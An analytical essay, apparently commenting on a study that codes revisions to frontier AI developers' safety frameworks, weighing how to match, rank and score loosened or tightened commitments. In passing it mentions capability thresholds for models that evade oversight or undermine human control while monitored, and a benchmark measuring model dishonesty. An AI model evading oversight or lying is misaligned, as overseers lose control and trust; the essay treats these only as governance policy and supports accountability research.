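The two clauses match in category and object, but the later one promises less. The passage quoted in the appendix contains no sampling audit, no independent validation of threat modelling and no promise to inform management. Coding the clause as "relocated" should therefore not imply that the promise is unchanged. A codebook could record the move in one column and compare the two texts in another, as it would for any other match.

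Two other passages could also be matched to the audits. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections", including "a number of noteworthy security controls". The audits belonged to the ASL-3 Security Standard, so a coder could argue that this general promise still covers them and label them weakened instead of relocated. Anthropic also says on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments, that it engages "independent assessors" to evaluate its cybersecurity measures. That is arguably a closer match than the compliance framework, but the Hub is not among the companion documents Zhu collected. Coders who may search any page on a developer's website will find more relocations than coders limited to a fixed list, so the codebook should specify the list before coding starts.

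The match between the dropped "4x Effective Compute" trigger and the promise of a Risk Report every three to six months is less convincing. Effective Compute measures progress by combining raw computing power with better algorithms. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to carry out a comprehensive assessment when a model's improvement was equivalent to at least four times the training compute, or when six months' worth of later enhancements had accumulated. Zhu first recorded this trigger as removed, but changed the label to weakened after two of the three repeat codings matched it to the Risk Report promise.

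The new schedule resembles only half of the old trigger. It can stand in for the six-month limit, since a Risk Report must include evaluation results for each model it covers, but it does not depend on how much a model has improved. Another clause in the same section of Version 3.0 is a better match for the half that depends on improvement. If Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the latest Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the model affects the report's analysis. A one-to-many match would capture both halves of the trigger. It would also identify the losses more exactly as the fourfold figure and the duty to run a full assessment whenever a model passes it.

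The choice of counterpart also affects whether a change counts as announced. When the trigger had no counterpart, its loss counted as a removal that Anthropic's announcement never mentioned. After Zhu matched the trigger to the Risk Report schedule, which the announcement does describe, the change counted as partially announced.

Coders have to decide how much of a commitment's object must survive for the commitment to count as weakened rather than removed. In the 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling "external research and government access" for model releases, to deepen testing. Zhu first coded this promise as removed, and it appears in one note as a headline example. All three repeat codings instead cited a clause in version 2 that gives OpenAI discretion over third-party evaluation, and Zhu changed the label to weakened.

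That is reasonable if the object is outside testing of OpenAI's models, but less convincing if it is access for particular groups, because a company can hire an evaluator without giving governments or independent researchers any access. Coders can ask whether someone who had relied on the old promise would turn to the new passage to find out what they can now expect. A professional evaluator probably would, but an academic who wanted access for research might find nothing relevant there. Splitting the promise by beneficiary would let coders label the two cases differently.

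These corrections hardly affect Zhu's figure for the share of changes that loosened a commitment, because that figure combines weakened, removed and relocated commitments. They affect the count of removals much more. Zhu found only 31 removals in the eight version pairs for which the developer published an account, so accepting a few more counterparts would noticeably reduce that number.

Counting a relocation as a loosening is debatable. Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and the Frontier Compliance Framework as its way of complying with California's law on frontier AI, so a promise could gain legal weight by moving from the first to the second. Zhu recorded only eight relocations, and the loosening share stays at 75% without them.

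The record of a match should include the counterpart's text. In Zhu's appendix, the entries for the compute trigger and OpenAI's external access have "NONE" in place of the later text, although the notes identify a counterpart, so a critic has to look up the passage before judging the match. An entry for a removal should list the documents the coder searched, because the reliability of a "no counterpart" finding depends on that search.

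### Replaced, withdrawn and incomplete texts

Matching also depends on having the right documents. Zhu listed each developer's versions from primary sources and never assumed that a gap in the numbering meant a missing version. For each file, Zhu stored the original, a plain-text copy, the source and a SHA-256 hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If a developer replaces the file but keeps the version label, the new file will have a different hash.

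Developers had replaced nine files in the corpus in this way, and most of the differences were trivial. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft corrected "lor" to "low or". Zhu found material differences in only one replacement, Meta's, which changed the framework's scope and the trigger for withholding a model.

Coders must still decide which file represents a version. If they compare Meta's version 2 with the replacement file for version 1.1, they miss the changes Meta made between the original file and the replacement. If they compare it with the original file, they may attribute those changes to version 2, which came out a year later. Treating the replacement as a separate version avoids both errors.

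A new hash shows that a file changed, but the wording may still be the same. The first file of OpenAI's version 2 contained a hidden duplicate of one passage, which appeared twice when Zhu extracted the text. A coder who compared that extraction with the replacement file could have mistaken the missing duplicate for a deletion.

Automated monitoring multiplies such errors. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that tracks companies' policy documents, logged 251 sentence-level modifications in one update to a description of an Anthropic model. Many corrected spacing, punctuation and page layout, and the service found no apparent change in the safety findings.

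In another case, the service recorded a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework on 4 September 2026 and withdrew the record in October. ConductAtlas' *Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) explains that the two captures contained the same text. The older extraction software had treated page titles, navigation, link labels and similar text as part of the document. ConductAtlas' *Version history* (2026), the service's timeline for the framework, lists further edits on 20, 23, 24 and 30 September to a document of about eight sentences. That is far too short for a framework, so the software was probably capturing an introductory web page. Coders should open the stored file before they trust an alert.

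Companion documents are harder to track because developers may edit or withdraw them between versions of the framework. Anthropic edits its Frontier Safety Roadmap in place and adds dated notes, one of which corrected a mistaken deadline in July 2026. It has promised to keep past Roadmaps available, but withdrew the first three versions of the Frontier Compliance Framework from the portal that hosts it.

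The withdrawal weakens the evidence that the security audits moved there. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, when the compliance framework was still in its first version. The passage Zhu quotes is from the 24 July version. The changelog for the intervening versions lists changes to risk tiers, thresholds and terminology, but not to the security section, so the passage was probably there from the start, though confirming this would require a copy of the first version. If it was there, it coexisted for two months with the fuller promise in version 2.2, and the change is better described as the removal of the more detailed of two descriptions of the audits than as a move.

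Timing can also rule out a companion document. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework thirteen months after version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, and Zhu did not consult it for that pair. A promise dropped from one document in April 2025 and added to another in May 2026 was not published anywhere for over a year, so it counts as a removal followed by a reintroduction. The simplest rule is to accept a companion only if it was public on the day the new framework took effect. Under that rule, Anthropic's audits would be coded as relocated only provisionally until someone produced the first compliance framework.

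An incomplete older text affects the reverse scan most. Naver's 2024 framework survives in English only as a summary page, so a promise that was in the full policy but not in the summary will look new when it appears in version 2.0. Zhu recorded nine additions among Naver's 24 material changes and warns that this count of additions is too high. False additions affect the share of changes missing from Naver's account. The share of traced commitments that loosened is safer because it excludes additions.

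## Deciding whether a commitment changed and in which direction

Once a commitment is matched to its counterpart in the other version, the coder compares the two passages to see whether the developer now has to do anything different. If so, the change is material, and the coder decides whether it tightens or loosens the commitment. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters at least one of six dimensions: scope, threshold or trigger, actor, obligation strength, disclosure, and consequence.

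The table below gives one real pair for each dimension. The scope pair comes from *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of version 3.0. The threshold and consequence pairs come from Zhu's appendix. The other three come from *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which compares xAI's February and August 2025 versions.

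| Dimension | What counts as tighter | Earlier version | Later version | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The promise covers more models, risks or situations | DeepMind reviews safety cases before external launches | For advanced AI-research thresholds, it also reviews them for large internal deployments | Tighter |
| Threshold or trigger | The duty starts at a lower capability, or sooner | A model "can or has been used to accelerate AI development" | A model "has been used to accelerate AI development" | Looser |
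| Actor | More outsiders, or more independent ones, take part | Outside red teams test xAI's safeguards | xAI no longer promises outside testing of safeguards | Looser |
| Obligation strength | The verb is more binding | xAI commits to notify law enforcement "immediately" | "we may notify" | Looser |
| Disclosure | More information reaches more people | xAI shares unredacted documents with "qualified" red teams | The red teams must be "vetted and qualified" | Looser |
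| Consequence | A result obliges the developer to do more | Anthropic pauses scaling or delays deployment if it cannot meet its safety procedures | Anthropic will "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" | Looser |

The direction always refers to the developer's own duty. Changing "qualified" to "vetted and qualified" is recorded as xAI having to disclose less, because the extra condition applies to the red teams and reduces the number of people xAI has to share documents with. The label doesn't indicate whether the change is desirable, and a security specialist might welcome it.

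Coders should also ignore how the developer describes the change. Flynn and colleagues wrote that DeepMind had "sharpened" its capability thresholds in version 3.0. But DeepMind dropped the words "can or" from the threshold for AI research, so a model that could speed up AI development no longer crosses the threshold until someone has used it that way.

Zhu treats rewording that doesn't change a commitment's strength, reorganisation, typographical fixes and updated cross-references as neutral. For example, the introduction to version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes a framework that "enables AI innovation and deployment". In version 3.1, the company inserted "Google's" before "AI". A comparison program flags this edit, but it doesn't change DeepMind's duties.

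Some changes don't clearly fit any of the six dimensions. None is explicitly about timing or method, although Zhu found 65 material changes to how developers carry out evaluations. Microsoft's review interval fits best under "threshold or trigger", because it determines when a duty is due. Replacing one kind of test with another could count as a change of scope, but the fit is weak. A codebook should state where such changes belong, or two coders who agree that a clause changed may record different reasons.

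### The ladder of obligation words

To judge obligation strength, coders need a ranking of verbs. Zhu's ladder has four rungs.

| Rung | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | must, will, commit to, and present-tense statements of practice |
| 2 | intend to, aim to, expect to |
| 3 | may, could, consider |
| 4 (weakest) | recommend, encourage |

A commitment tightens when its verb moves up a rung and loosens when its verb moves down. Replacing "must" with "will" is neutral, since both are on the top rung. Zhu's rule for recognising commitments also includes "shall" and "plan", which are missing from the ladder. "Shall" presumably belongs on the top rung and "plan" on the second, but the codebook should assign every verb to a rung.

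Zhu bases the ladder on *Reading Law* (2012), in which the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia and the legal lexicographer Bryan Garner catalogued principles for interpreting legal texts. One is that mandatory words impose a duty, while permissive words grant discretion. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, follows this distinction. In the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large developer "shall" publish a framework and "may" redact trade secrets from it. The developer is "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

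The comparison with statutes has limits. A statutory "may" often permits something that would otherwise be prohibited. For example, a California developer that redacted its framework without such permission would breach its duty to publish. A developer needs no permission from its own framework, so "we may notify law enforcement" neither requires nor allows anything new. The second rung has no real equivalent in statutes, because legislatures have little reason to record what the people they regulate hope to do.

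Zhu's rule for present-tense statements is more open to dispute. It gives "we test every model" the same rank as "we will test every model", on the grounds that developers use the present tense in policy documents for standing commitments. A developer could object that it was only describing its practice on the day of publication, so changing that practice later would not break a promise.

SB 53 weakens that objection for the developers it covers. They must "comply with" a framework that "describes how" they approach thresholds, safeguards and other matters, so they must do what they describe. Stelling and colleagues note that fines can reach $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The objection is stronger for documents outside the statute, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes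 as voluntary.

The ladder is easy to apply to Google DeepMind's rules for updating safety cases. When Google DeepMind (2025) released version 2.0, it described a safety case as an "assessable argument" that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. In that version, DeepMind promised that each safety case "will be updated" as it carried out red-teaming and revised its threat models. Under version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The change is a loosening because the verb falls from the first rung to the third and DeepMind can now decide that no update is necessary. Stelling and colleagues lowered a score because of it, yet they found DeepMind the most explicit of the twelve developers about monitoring whether its safeguards work, and quoted the weaker sentence as their evidence.

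The ladder can mislead coders who look only at the verb. Microsoft wrote in the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) that it "will revisit our list of tracked capabilities frequently". The verb is on the top rung, but almost any schedule could count as frequent. A promise to "aim to" revisit the list every quarter would rank lower, even though it is more specific. Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "where relevant" also make promises vaguer, so coders should treat adding one to a firm promise as a loss of strength, even if "will" remains.

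The ladder also gives the wrong result for exceptions. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. If OpenAI changed that permission to "we will adjust", the verb would move up two rungs even though the safeguards would be less certain to stay in place. Before using the ladder, the coder should check that the verb governs a protective action.

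### Lists after "including" and "such as"

Developers often follow a general promise with a list, and a revision may drop an item. Under Zhu's rule, whether the deletion is material depends on the words that introduce the list. A list after "including" defines the scope of the promise, so deleting an item is material. A list after "such as", "for example" or "e.g." only illustrates the promise, so deleting an item is neutral as long as the promise stays the same. A list with no such introduction also defines scope if it forms the operative content of the clause.

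Suppose a developer promises to "test for dangerous capabilities, including cyber attacks and biological weapons". Deleting the reference to biological weapons would loosen the promise. If the original had said "such as" instead of "including", the deletion would be neutral, since the duty to test for dangerous capabilities would stay the same.

This rule also draws on *Reading Law*, but less directly. Under Scalia and Garner's principle, "include" normally introduces an incomplete list. Lawyers use this principle to decide whether a provision covers something its drafters did not name, whereas framework coders want to know whether the named items are guaranteed. Zhu sensibly infers that an incomplete list still guarantees everything on it, but that inference is not part of Scalia and Garner's principle.

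Both rules assume that drafters choose these words carefully. Legislative drafters generally do, but a policy team may switch from "including" to "such as" to avoid repetition. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) accept that "purposive interpretation" is particularly important, which means reading each provision in light of its aim of assessing and reducing risk rather than strictly by its wording. A coder who read frameworks this way would ask whether removing an item made the promise less protective, whichever word introduced it. But coders would then disagree more often, because they would first have to agree on the aim.

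One of Zhu's own anchor cases is hard to reconcile with the list rule. In version 2.0, DeepMind set its AI-research threshold at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, DeepMind changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Zhu codes the change as weakened because DeepMind removed a number. But the number was introduced by "e.g.", so a coder who applied the rule literally would treat its removal as neutral.

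Zhu's label is still defensible. "Substantially" is vague, and the example was the only guide to its meaning. Without the example, DeepMind has more freedom to decide that a speed-up is not substantial. However, if the new baseline of "historical rates" includes decades of slower progress, a smaller speed-up might now cross the threshold. The deletion of "can or" is a firmer basis for calling the change a loosening. The list rule needs an exception for vague thresholds, where an example is material if it is the only measure the reader has.

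Meta's edits to version 1.1 of its framework raise the reverse problem. One condition for a catastrophic outcome is that it must be "net new". Meta changed "i.e." to "e.g." before the list of ways an outcome could be new, such as its scale or the actor behind it. Zhu judged the edit not material. But "e.g." makes the list open rather than complete, so an outcome could now qualify in a way Meta had not listed, and on that reading the edit slightly tightens the framework.

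### The six outcome codes

After comparing the passages, the coder gives each commitment one of Zhu's six outcome codes. Five describe what happened to an existing commitment, and the sixth is for new ones. The codes correspond to the labels tightening, loosening and neutral as follows.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | No material change | Anthropic's promise on employee agreements, identical in versions 2.2 and 3.0 | Neutral |
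| Strengthened | At least one dimension is tighter and none is looser | DeepMind's higher security standard for misuse risks in version 3.1 | Tightening |
| Weakened | At least one dimension is looser | DeepMind's updates to safety cases | Loosening |
| Removed | No counterpart anywhere | Anthropic's promise to delete model weights | Loosening |
| Relocated | The promise survives only in a companion document or a non-binding section | Anthropic's security audits | Loosening in Zhu's totals |
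| Added | No antecedent in the earlier version | DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels in version 3.1 | Counted separately |

The example of a strengthened commitment is one of the clearer cases among recent revisions. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the revision, the new Security Level 2+ extends an existing standard to cover threats from insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. If a change tightens a commitment in one respect and loosens it in another, Zhu codes it as weakened and flags it as mixed.

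The lowest level of the obligation ladder overlaps with the relocation code. When a developer turns its own promise into a recommendation for the whole industry, the verb is weaker, but Zhu codes the promise as relocated. A codebook should include a rule for which code takes priority, because otherwise two coders could code the same loosening differently.

Additions need their own rule because the earlier version has no text to compare. A new duty is normally a tightening. For example, DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels trigger an assessment before a model reaches the more serious Critical Capability Levels. But new text can also loosen an old commitment by creating an exception to it. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI added a footnote saying that models distilled or fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures. In version 3.0, DeepMind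 added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

Zhu codes both provisions as weakened, even though neither had equivalent text in the earlier version. This makes sense because each adds an exception to a promise the developer had already made. Before recording an addition, the coder should therefore ask whether the new sentence creates a duty or limits one. If it limits one, the coder should compare the promise before and after the exception was added.

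How coders score additions also has a large effect on the totals. In Zhu's data, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) are loosenings. Counting all 173 additions in the data as tightenings would lower the share of loosenings to about 48%.

Developers arguably deserve credit for new duties, which is a reason to include additions. But the result would then depend heavily on how finely the coder divides new text, and ten new reporting procedures may not make up for one lost promise to pause. The 75% figure describes what happened to promises that people could already rely on. Researchers should publish it alongside the number of additions.

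### A test based on permitted conduct

The six dimensions help coders find changes, but they do not precisely define "tighter". A more precise definition compares the conduct each version permits. Let P(A) be the set of all courses of action a developer could take without breaking the earlier version of a commitment, A, and let P(B) be the corresponding set for the later version, B. Version B is tighter than A if P(A) contains everything in P(B) and at least one other course of action.

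The coder tries to think of conduct that would satisfy the earlier version but break the later one, and of conduct that would do the reverse.

| Satisfies A but breaks B? | Satisfies B but breaks A? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Tightening |
| No | Yes | Loosening |
| No | No | Neutral |
| Yes | Yes | Not comparable |

Microsoft's move from a six-month to a twelve-month review interval is a loosening by this test, because a yearly review satisfies only the new version. Microsoft said it was aligning the schedule with regulation, but the change still counts as a loosening because the law sets a minimum and Microsoft had previously promised more.

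The consequence pair from Anthropic's first revision is a loosening by the same test, because pausing would satisfy either version but continuing under interim measures would satisfy only version 2.0. Anthropic did require those measures to provide the same level of assurance as the full safeguards. Someone who trusts Anthropic to judge whether they do may think little was lost, but version 2.0 still allows the company to continue in circumstances where it had promised to stop.

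The test also works for weaker verbs. A company that tries to run an evaluation but runs out of time has broken a commitment that says "we will evaluate" but kept one that says "we aim to evaluate". The test is harder to apply when a clause depends on someone's opinion, as in DeepMind's 2025 change to its governance arrangements.

Version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework named its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0 refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". Review by one of the councils would normally satisfy both versions, but review by some other committee would satisfy only version 3.0. Zhu codes the change as weakened, and Stelling and colleagues lowered DeepMind's score for advisory and challenge functions.

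There are two objections to that label. First, version 2.0 joined the councils' names with "and/or", so DeepMind could already choose just one, and the old wording narrowed its choice only slightly. Second, a named council might be unsuitable for a particular decision, and using it would then satisfy the old wording but arguably not the new. However, DeepMind decides what is "appropriate", so the new wording is looser in practice. If an outside body decided, the two versions would not be comparable.

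DeepMind may not have seen this as a change. When it announced version 2.0 in February 2025, it wrote that the "appropriate corporate governance body" would review safety cases, even though the framework itself named the councils, so the generic phrase may have been the company's usual shorthand. Whatever DeepMind intended, outsiders can no longer check whether the responsible body has met, as they could when the councils were named.

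Meta's unannounced edits need the closest reading. The replacement file for version 1.1 contains seven kinds of difference, two of which Zhu considers material. In the first of these two, Meta deleted "most advanced" and "match or" from the sentence that sets the framework's scope. Zhu reads the deletion of "match or" as excluding models that equal the frontier but do not exceed it. Meta could then release such a model without following the framework, which the old text did not allow. Deleting "most advanced" on its own would tend to widen the scope, but Zhu reads the overall change as a loosening. A coder should therefore test the whole sentence rather than each deletion separately.

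The second material edit changes the condition for withholding a model from release. Under the original file, Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards "a catastrophic outcome". The replacement changes this phrase to "a threat scenario". If a threat scenario is one particular route to a catastrophic outcome, the new condition is narrower, because it does not cover a model that helps someone along a route Meta has not described. If a scenario can also unfold without ending in catastrophe, the new condition covers some cases that the old one did not, and the versions are not comparable. The coder has to look up Meta's definition of a threat scenario before choosing a label.

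Other revisions replace one kind of requirement with another, leaving two versions that are clearly not comparable. Naver's 2024 framework set a goal of evaluating AI systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Zhu matches this to version 2.0's assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards. A company that tested every quarter but launched a product between tests without an assessment would meet the old standard and break the new one. A company that assessed every launch but tested only twice a year would probably do the reverse. Zhu codes the change as weakened, which may be a fair overall judgement, but the test cannot support it.

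DeepMind's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are another example. Version 2.0 based them on specific abilities, such as help with "dual-use scientific protocols", while version 3.0 bases them on how much a model helps in "reference scenarios". Some models might cross only the old threshold and others only the new one, and outsiders cannot tell which models those are without seeing the scenarios.

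The test gives a combined result over several versions only when all the changes go in the same direction. If version 2 is looser than version 1, and version 3 is looser than version 2, version 3 is looser than version 1. If a loosening is followed by a tightening, the coder has to compare the first and third versions directly.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53 requires a large developer that "makes a material modification to its frontier AI framework" to publish the new text with "a justification for that modification within 30 days". The European Union's code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. For every update, signatories must include "a changelog, describing how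 and why the Framework has been updated".

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | A "material modification" | Any update |
| Explanation required | A justification | A changelog, with a version number and date |
| Who gets the new version | The public | The EU's AI Office, without redactions |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after the developer confirms the update |
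| Regular review | At least once a year | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to doubt the framework or the developer's adherence to it |

SB 53 defines "deploy" and "property" but not "material modification". It requires a developer's framework to describe how the company decides that a model has been "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", but not how it decides that a change to the framework itself is material. The developer therefore makes the first judgement about materiality, without having to publish a test.

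Zhu's definition could fill part of that gap, but it covers changes to individual commitments, while SB 53 refers to a modification of the framework as a whole. A developer could accept that it had lengthened one review interval and still argue that the framework had not materially changed. A regulator could prevent that argument by treating any material change to a commitment as a material modification of the framework. Developers would then have to justify many small edits, though a sentence might be enough for each.

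The EU code uses "materially" differently. A signatory has to reassess its framework early if it has reason to believe the framework's adequacy has been "materially undermined". The examples include serious incidents and changes in a model's capabilities, so materiality here depends on risk, not wording. A developer could weaken a promise without making any current model more dangerous, which would be material in Zhu's sense but might not trigger an early reassessment. Conversely, a new capability can make a framework inadequate without any change to its text.

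Neither set of rules requires developers to list the commitments they changed or to say whether each became stricter. Microsoft's changelog entry on its review interval arguably explains how and why the framework changed, but not whether the commitment became stricter or weaker. Zhu argues that developers should have to list every material change and its direction. To do this, they would need something like a codebook, including a rule for changes that are not comparable.

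### The definitions Zhu rejected

Zhu considered three other ways to define a material change. The first was to count every textual edit. This method requires no judgement, and a developer could not hide a change by calling it a clarification. But trivial edits inflate the count. In August 2026, for example, ConductAtlas logged an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework because OpenAI had replaced one featured article with another on the web page. A list of edits is still a useful starting point because a coder can use it to check that every edit has a label.

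Zhu's second alternative was to score both versions against an external rubric, such as the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used. The advantage is that experts choose the criteria for their importance to safety, whereas Zhu's definition gives the same weight to a lost pause commitment and a longer meeting schedule. A rubric can also detect changes between versions. Stelling and colleagues linked five groups of changes in DeepMind's version 3.0, including those to safety cases and governance bodies, to lower scores on particular criteria. Zhu rejected this option mainly because a rubric misses changes outside its criteria.

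The third option was to code only obligation strength. This would be the easiest to apply consistently, and a program could do much of the work by searching for verbs. But Zhu found that most material changes in the corpus are changes of scope, actor or consequence. A coder who looked only at verbs would miss Microsoft's longer interval, because Microsoft wrote "we will have an explicit discussion" in both versions. They would also miss Meta's narrower scope and the deletion of "can or" from DeepMind's threshold.

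## Changes whose direction is ambiguous

The permitted-conduct test gives no clear direction for many revisions, or gives one only on a particular reading of the text. These cases fall into five kinds.

| Kind of change | Example | Why the direction is hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed change | Meta's rule for high-risk models | The developer drops a ban but adds a demand for evidence |
| Precise rule replaced by a vague one | xAI's limit on dishonesty | Outsiders cannot tell what the new rule allows |
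| Lower threshold with light duties | Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels | The framework covers more models but asks little for them |
| Limit that depends on competitors | OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards | The limit may or may not hold, depending on what others do |
| Promise exchanged for procedures | Anthropic's promise to pause | The loss and the gains are different in nature |

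### Mixed changes

Google DeepMind's latest revision contains a simple mixed change. Version 3.0 required the company to review the safety case for a model at one of its AI-research thresholds before any "large scale" internal deployment. Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", which it defines by use, such as automating AI research. The change removes the required review when a model is rolled out company-wide for routine office work, but may add one when a small team uses the model to automate research.

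Meta's 2026 revision is harder to code. Zhu quotes the rules for a model that reaches Meta's "high" risk threshold. In version 1.1 the rule was "Do not release", with an instruction to implement mitigations that would reduce the risk to moderate. In version 2 it is "Deploy with mitigations", and the model may be deployed externally if Meta has "strong additional evidence" that the mitigations can withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

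Zhu codes this change as weakened and flags it as mixed, presumably because the evidence requirement is new. But a condition on a new permission does not by itself make the framework stricter. If Meta could never release these models before and can now release some, it has more freedom, however strict the condition.

Whether this revision loosens or tightens the rule depends on whether "high" risk in version 1.1 described a model before or after mitigation. Suppose a model tests as high-risk, Meta adds filters, and the filtered model tests as moderate. If "high" described the model as first tested, version 1.1 prohibited its release, and the revision is a loosening. If "high" described the model after mitigation, Meta could already release it, and version 2 is stricter because it requires better evidence. The old instruction to reduce the risk to moderate supports the second reading, since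 there would be less reason to give it if release were prohibited anyway.

Meta's changelog describes the measure as changing from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so "loosening" is the better label. But it is uncertain what the old text meant, and a "mixed" flag does not convey that. A codebook should distinguish changes that both loosen and tighten a framework from changes that go in only one direction, when the coder cannot tell which.

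### Precise rules replaced by vague ones

In December 2025, xAI's criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies. xAI also planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. In June 2026, it replaced the MASK criterion with a general one. It applies this to each risk it identifies, "incorporating a margin of security", to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Zhu codes the change as weakened.

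The old limit was lenient, since a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass. It also covered only one kind of behaviour. A model that was fairly honest but gave dangerous help with biological weapons could meet the old criterion and fail the new one. A model with a dishonesty rate of 60% would fail the old criterion but could meet the new one if xAI judged the risk acceptable. The change is mixed because xAI widened the scope of its criterion but made the threshold less definite.

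"Weakened" is still a reasonable label, because xAI now decides for itself whether it has complied. Anyone able to run MASK could have shown that xAI had broken the old rule, but showing that it had broken the new one would require access to xAI's reasoning. None of Zhu's six dimensions covers this loss directly. A codebook could add a column for whether outsiders can check a commitment. Coders could then record that a rule had become uncheckable without guessing whether xAI will apply it more or less strictly.

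Zhu observes that when developers revise commitments about triggers and thresholds, they repeatedly remove a number. The best-known case is DeepMind's threshold for models that accelerate AI research, which changed in three ways between versions 2.0 and 3.0.

| Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Can or has been used" to accelerate AI development | "Has been used" | Looser |
| Substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x" | Substantial acceleration, with no figure | Unclear |
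| Compared with 2020–2024 rates | Compared with "historical rates" | Tighter if earlier progress was slower |

Zhu codes the threshold as weakened because the number was removed. The label is consistent with the codebook, and the deletion of "can or" is enough to justify it. But Zhu's reason is hard to reconcile with the rule that "e.g." text is only illustrative, and Zhu's adjudication note does not explain why this example should be an exception.

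The missing number is harder to interpret because the baseline changed with it. If AI progress in 2020–2024 was, say, 1.5 times as fast as the longer historical average, then doubling the 2020–2024 rate would mean tripling the historical one. If "substantially" still means roughly double, the new threshold is only twice the historical rate, or about 1.3 times the 2020–2024 rate, so a smaller acceleration would cross it. If DeepMind now takes "substantially" to mean fourfold, the threshold is higher than before. Zhu's entry has no "mixed" flag but probably should, since nobody outside DeepMind knows which figure the company has in mind.

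Google DeepMind can still act before a model has accelerated research. Under version 3.0, DeepMind sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may soon reach a critical level, and it may use information about its own research progress as well as test results. These provisions reduce the practical effect of deleting "can or", but they do not restore the old threshold. The neighbouring threshold, for models that can fully automate the work of a research team, still uses "can", so DeepMind has not given up thresholds based on what a model could do.

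In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the comparable threshold is the point at which a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The doubling and the baseline are both part of the rule, so if Anthropic removed either one, coders could not argue that it was only an example introduced by "e.g."

### Lower thresholds with lighter duties

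In version 3.1, DeepMind added two Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant but not severe", whereas its Critical Capability Levels concern "severe" harm. One of the new levels covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around oversight and work out what setting it is operating in.

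Tracked levels carry lighter duties than critical levels. When a model reaches a tracked level, Google DeepMind assesses the risk that remains after mitigation, but it prepares a safety case only at a critical level. It also recommends a specific security standard for each critical level but none for the tracked levels. A coder who compared the two tiers might therefore think the new tracked tier was weak.

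A codebook compares versions, not tiers, so the new weapons level in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework should be scored against version 3.0. Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind deemed a model's risk acceptable if the model had reached no critical level. A model that gave weapon-makers enough help to cause significant but not severe harm therefore needed no further assessment. Under version 3.1, the same model does need further assessment. The new level is a tightening, but a small one, because the duties attached to it are light.

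The stealth level, by contrast, already existed in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework as a critical level called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, which was defined in almost the same words. A coder who searched only for the name "Tracked Capability Level" would miss this counterpart and record an addition.

Google DeepMind's changes to this section between versions 3.0 and 3.1 point in both directions, but overall they are a tightening because they replace illustrative measures with commitments. DeepMind moved the threshold from the critical tier to the lower one, which looks like a loosening. It also dropped Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, which covered models that could undermine human control even while someone monitored their outputs. However, the section in version 3.0 was "illustrative only". Monitoring "may be applied" at Level 1, and DeepMind offered only continuing research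 for Level 2. In version 3.1, DeepMind "will carry out" periodic assessments at the stealth level and will add safeguards if it finds the internal risk unacceptable.

It remains unclear how much DeepMind has promised. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the earlier layer of risk management but criticises both definitions. DeepMind does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice, or which evaluations would show that a model has reached the stealth level. If the company sets "significant" close to "severe", few models will fall between the two weapons levels. The change would still tighten the framework, but it would have little effect.

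### Limits that depend on competitors

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. Under the conduct test, this clause is a loosening, because such a reduction would comply with version 2 but would have broken an unconditional promise to keep the safeguards. The commitment is weaker from the day the clause takes effect, even if no such release ever happens. Zhu codes the clause as weakened, and as announced because OpenAI listed it in the changelog.

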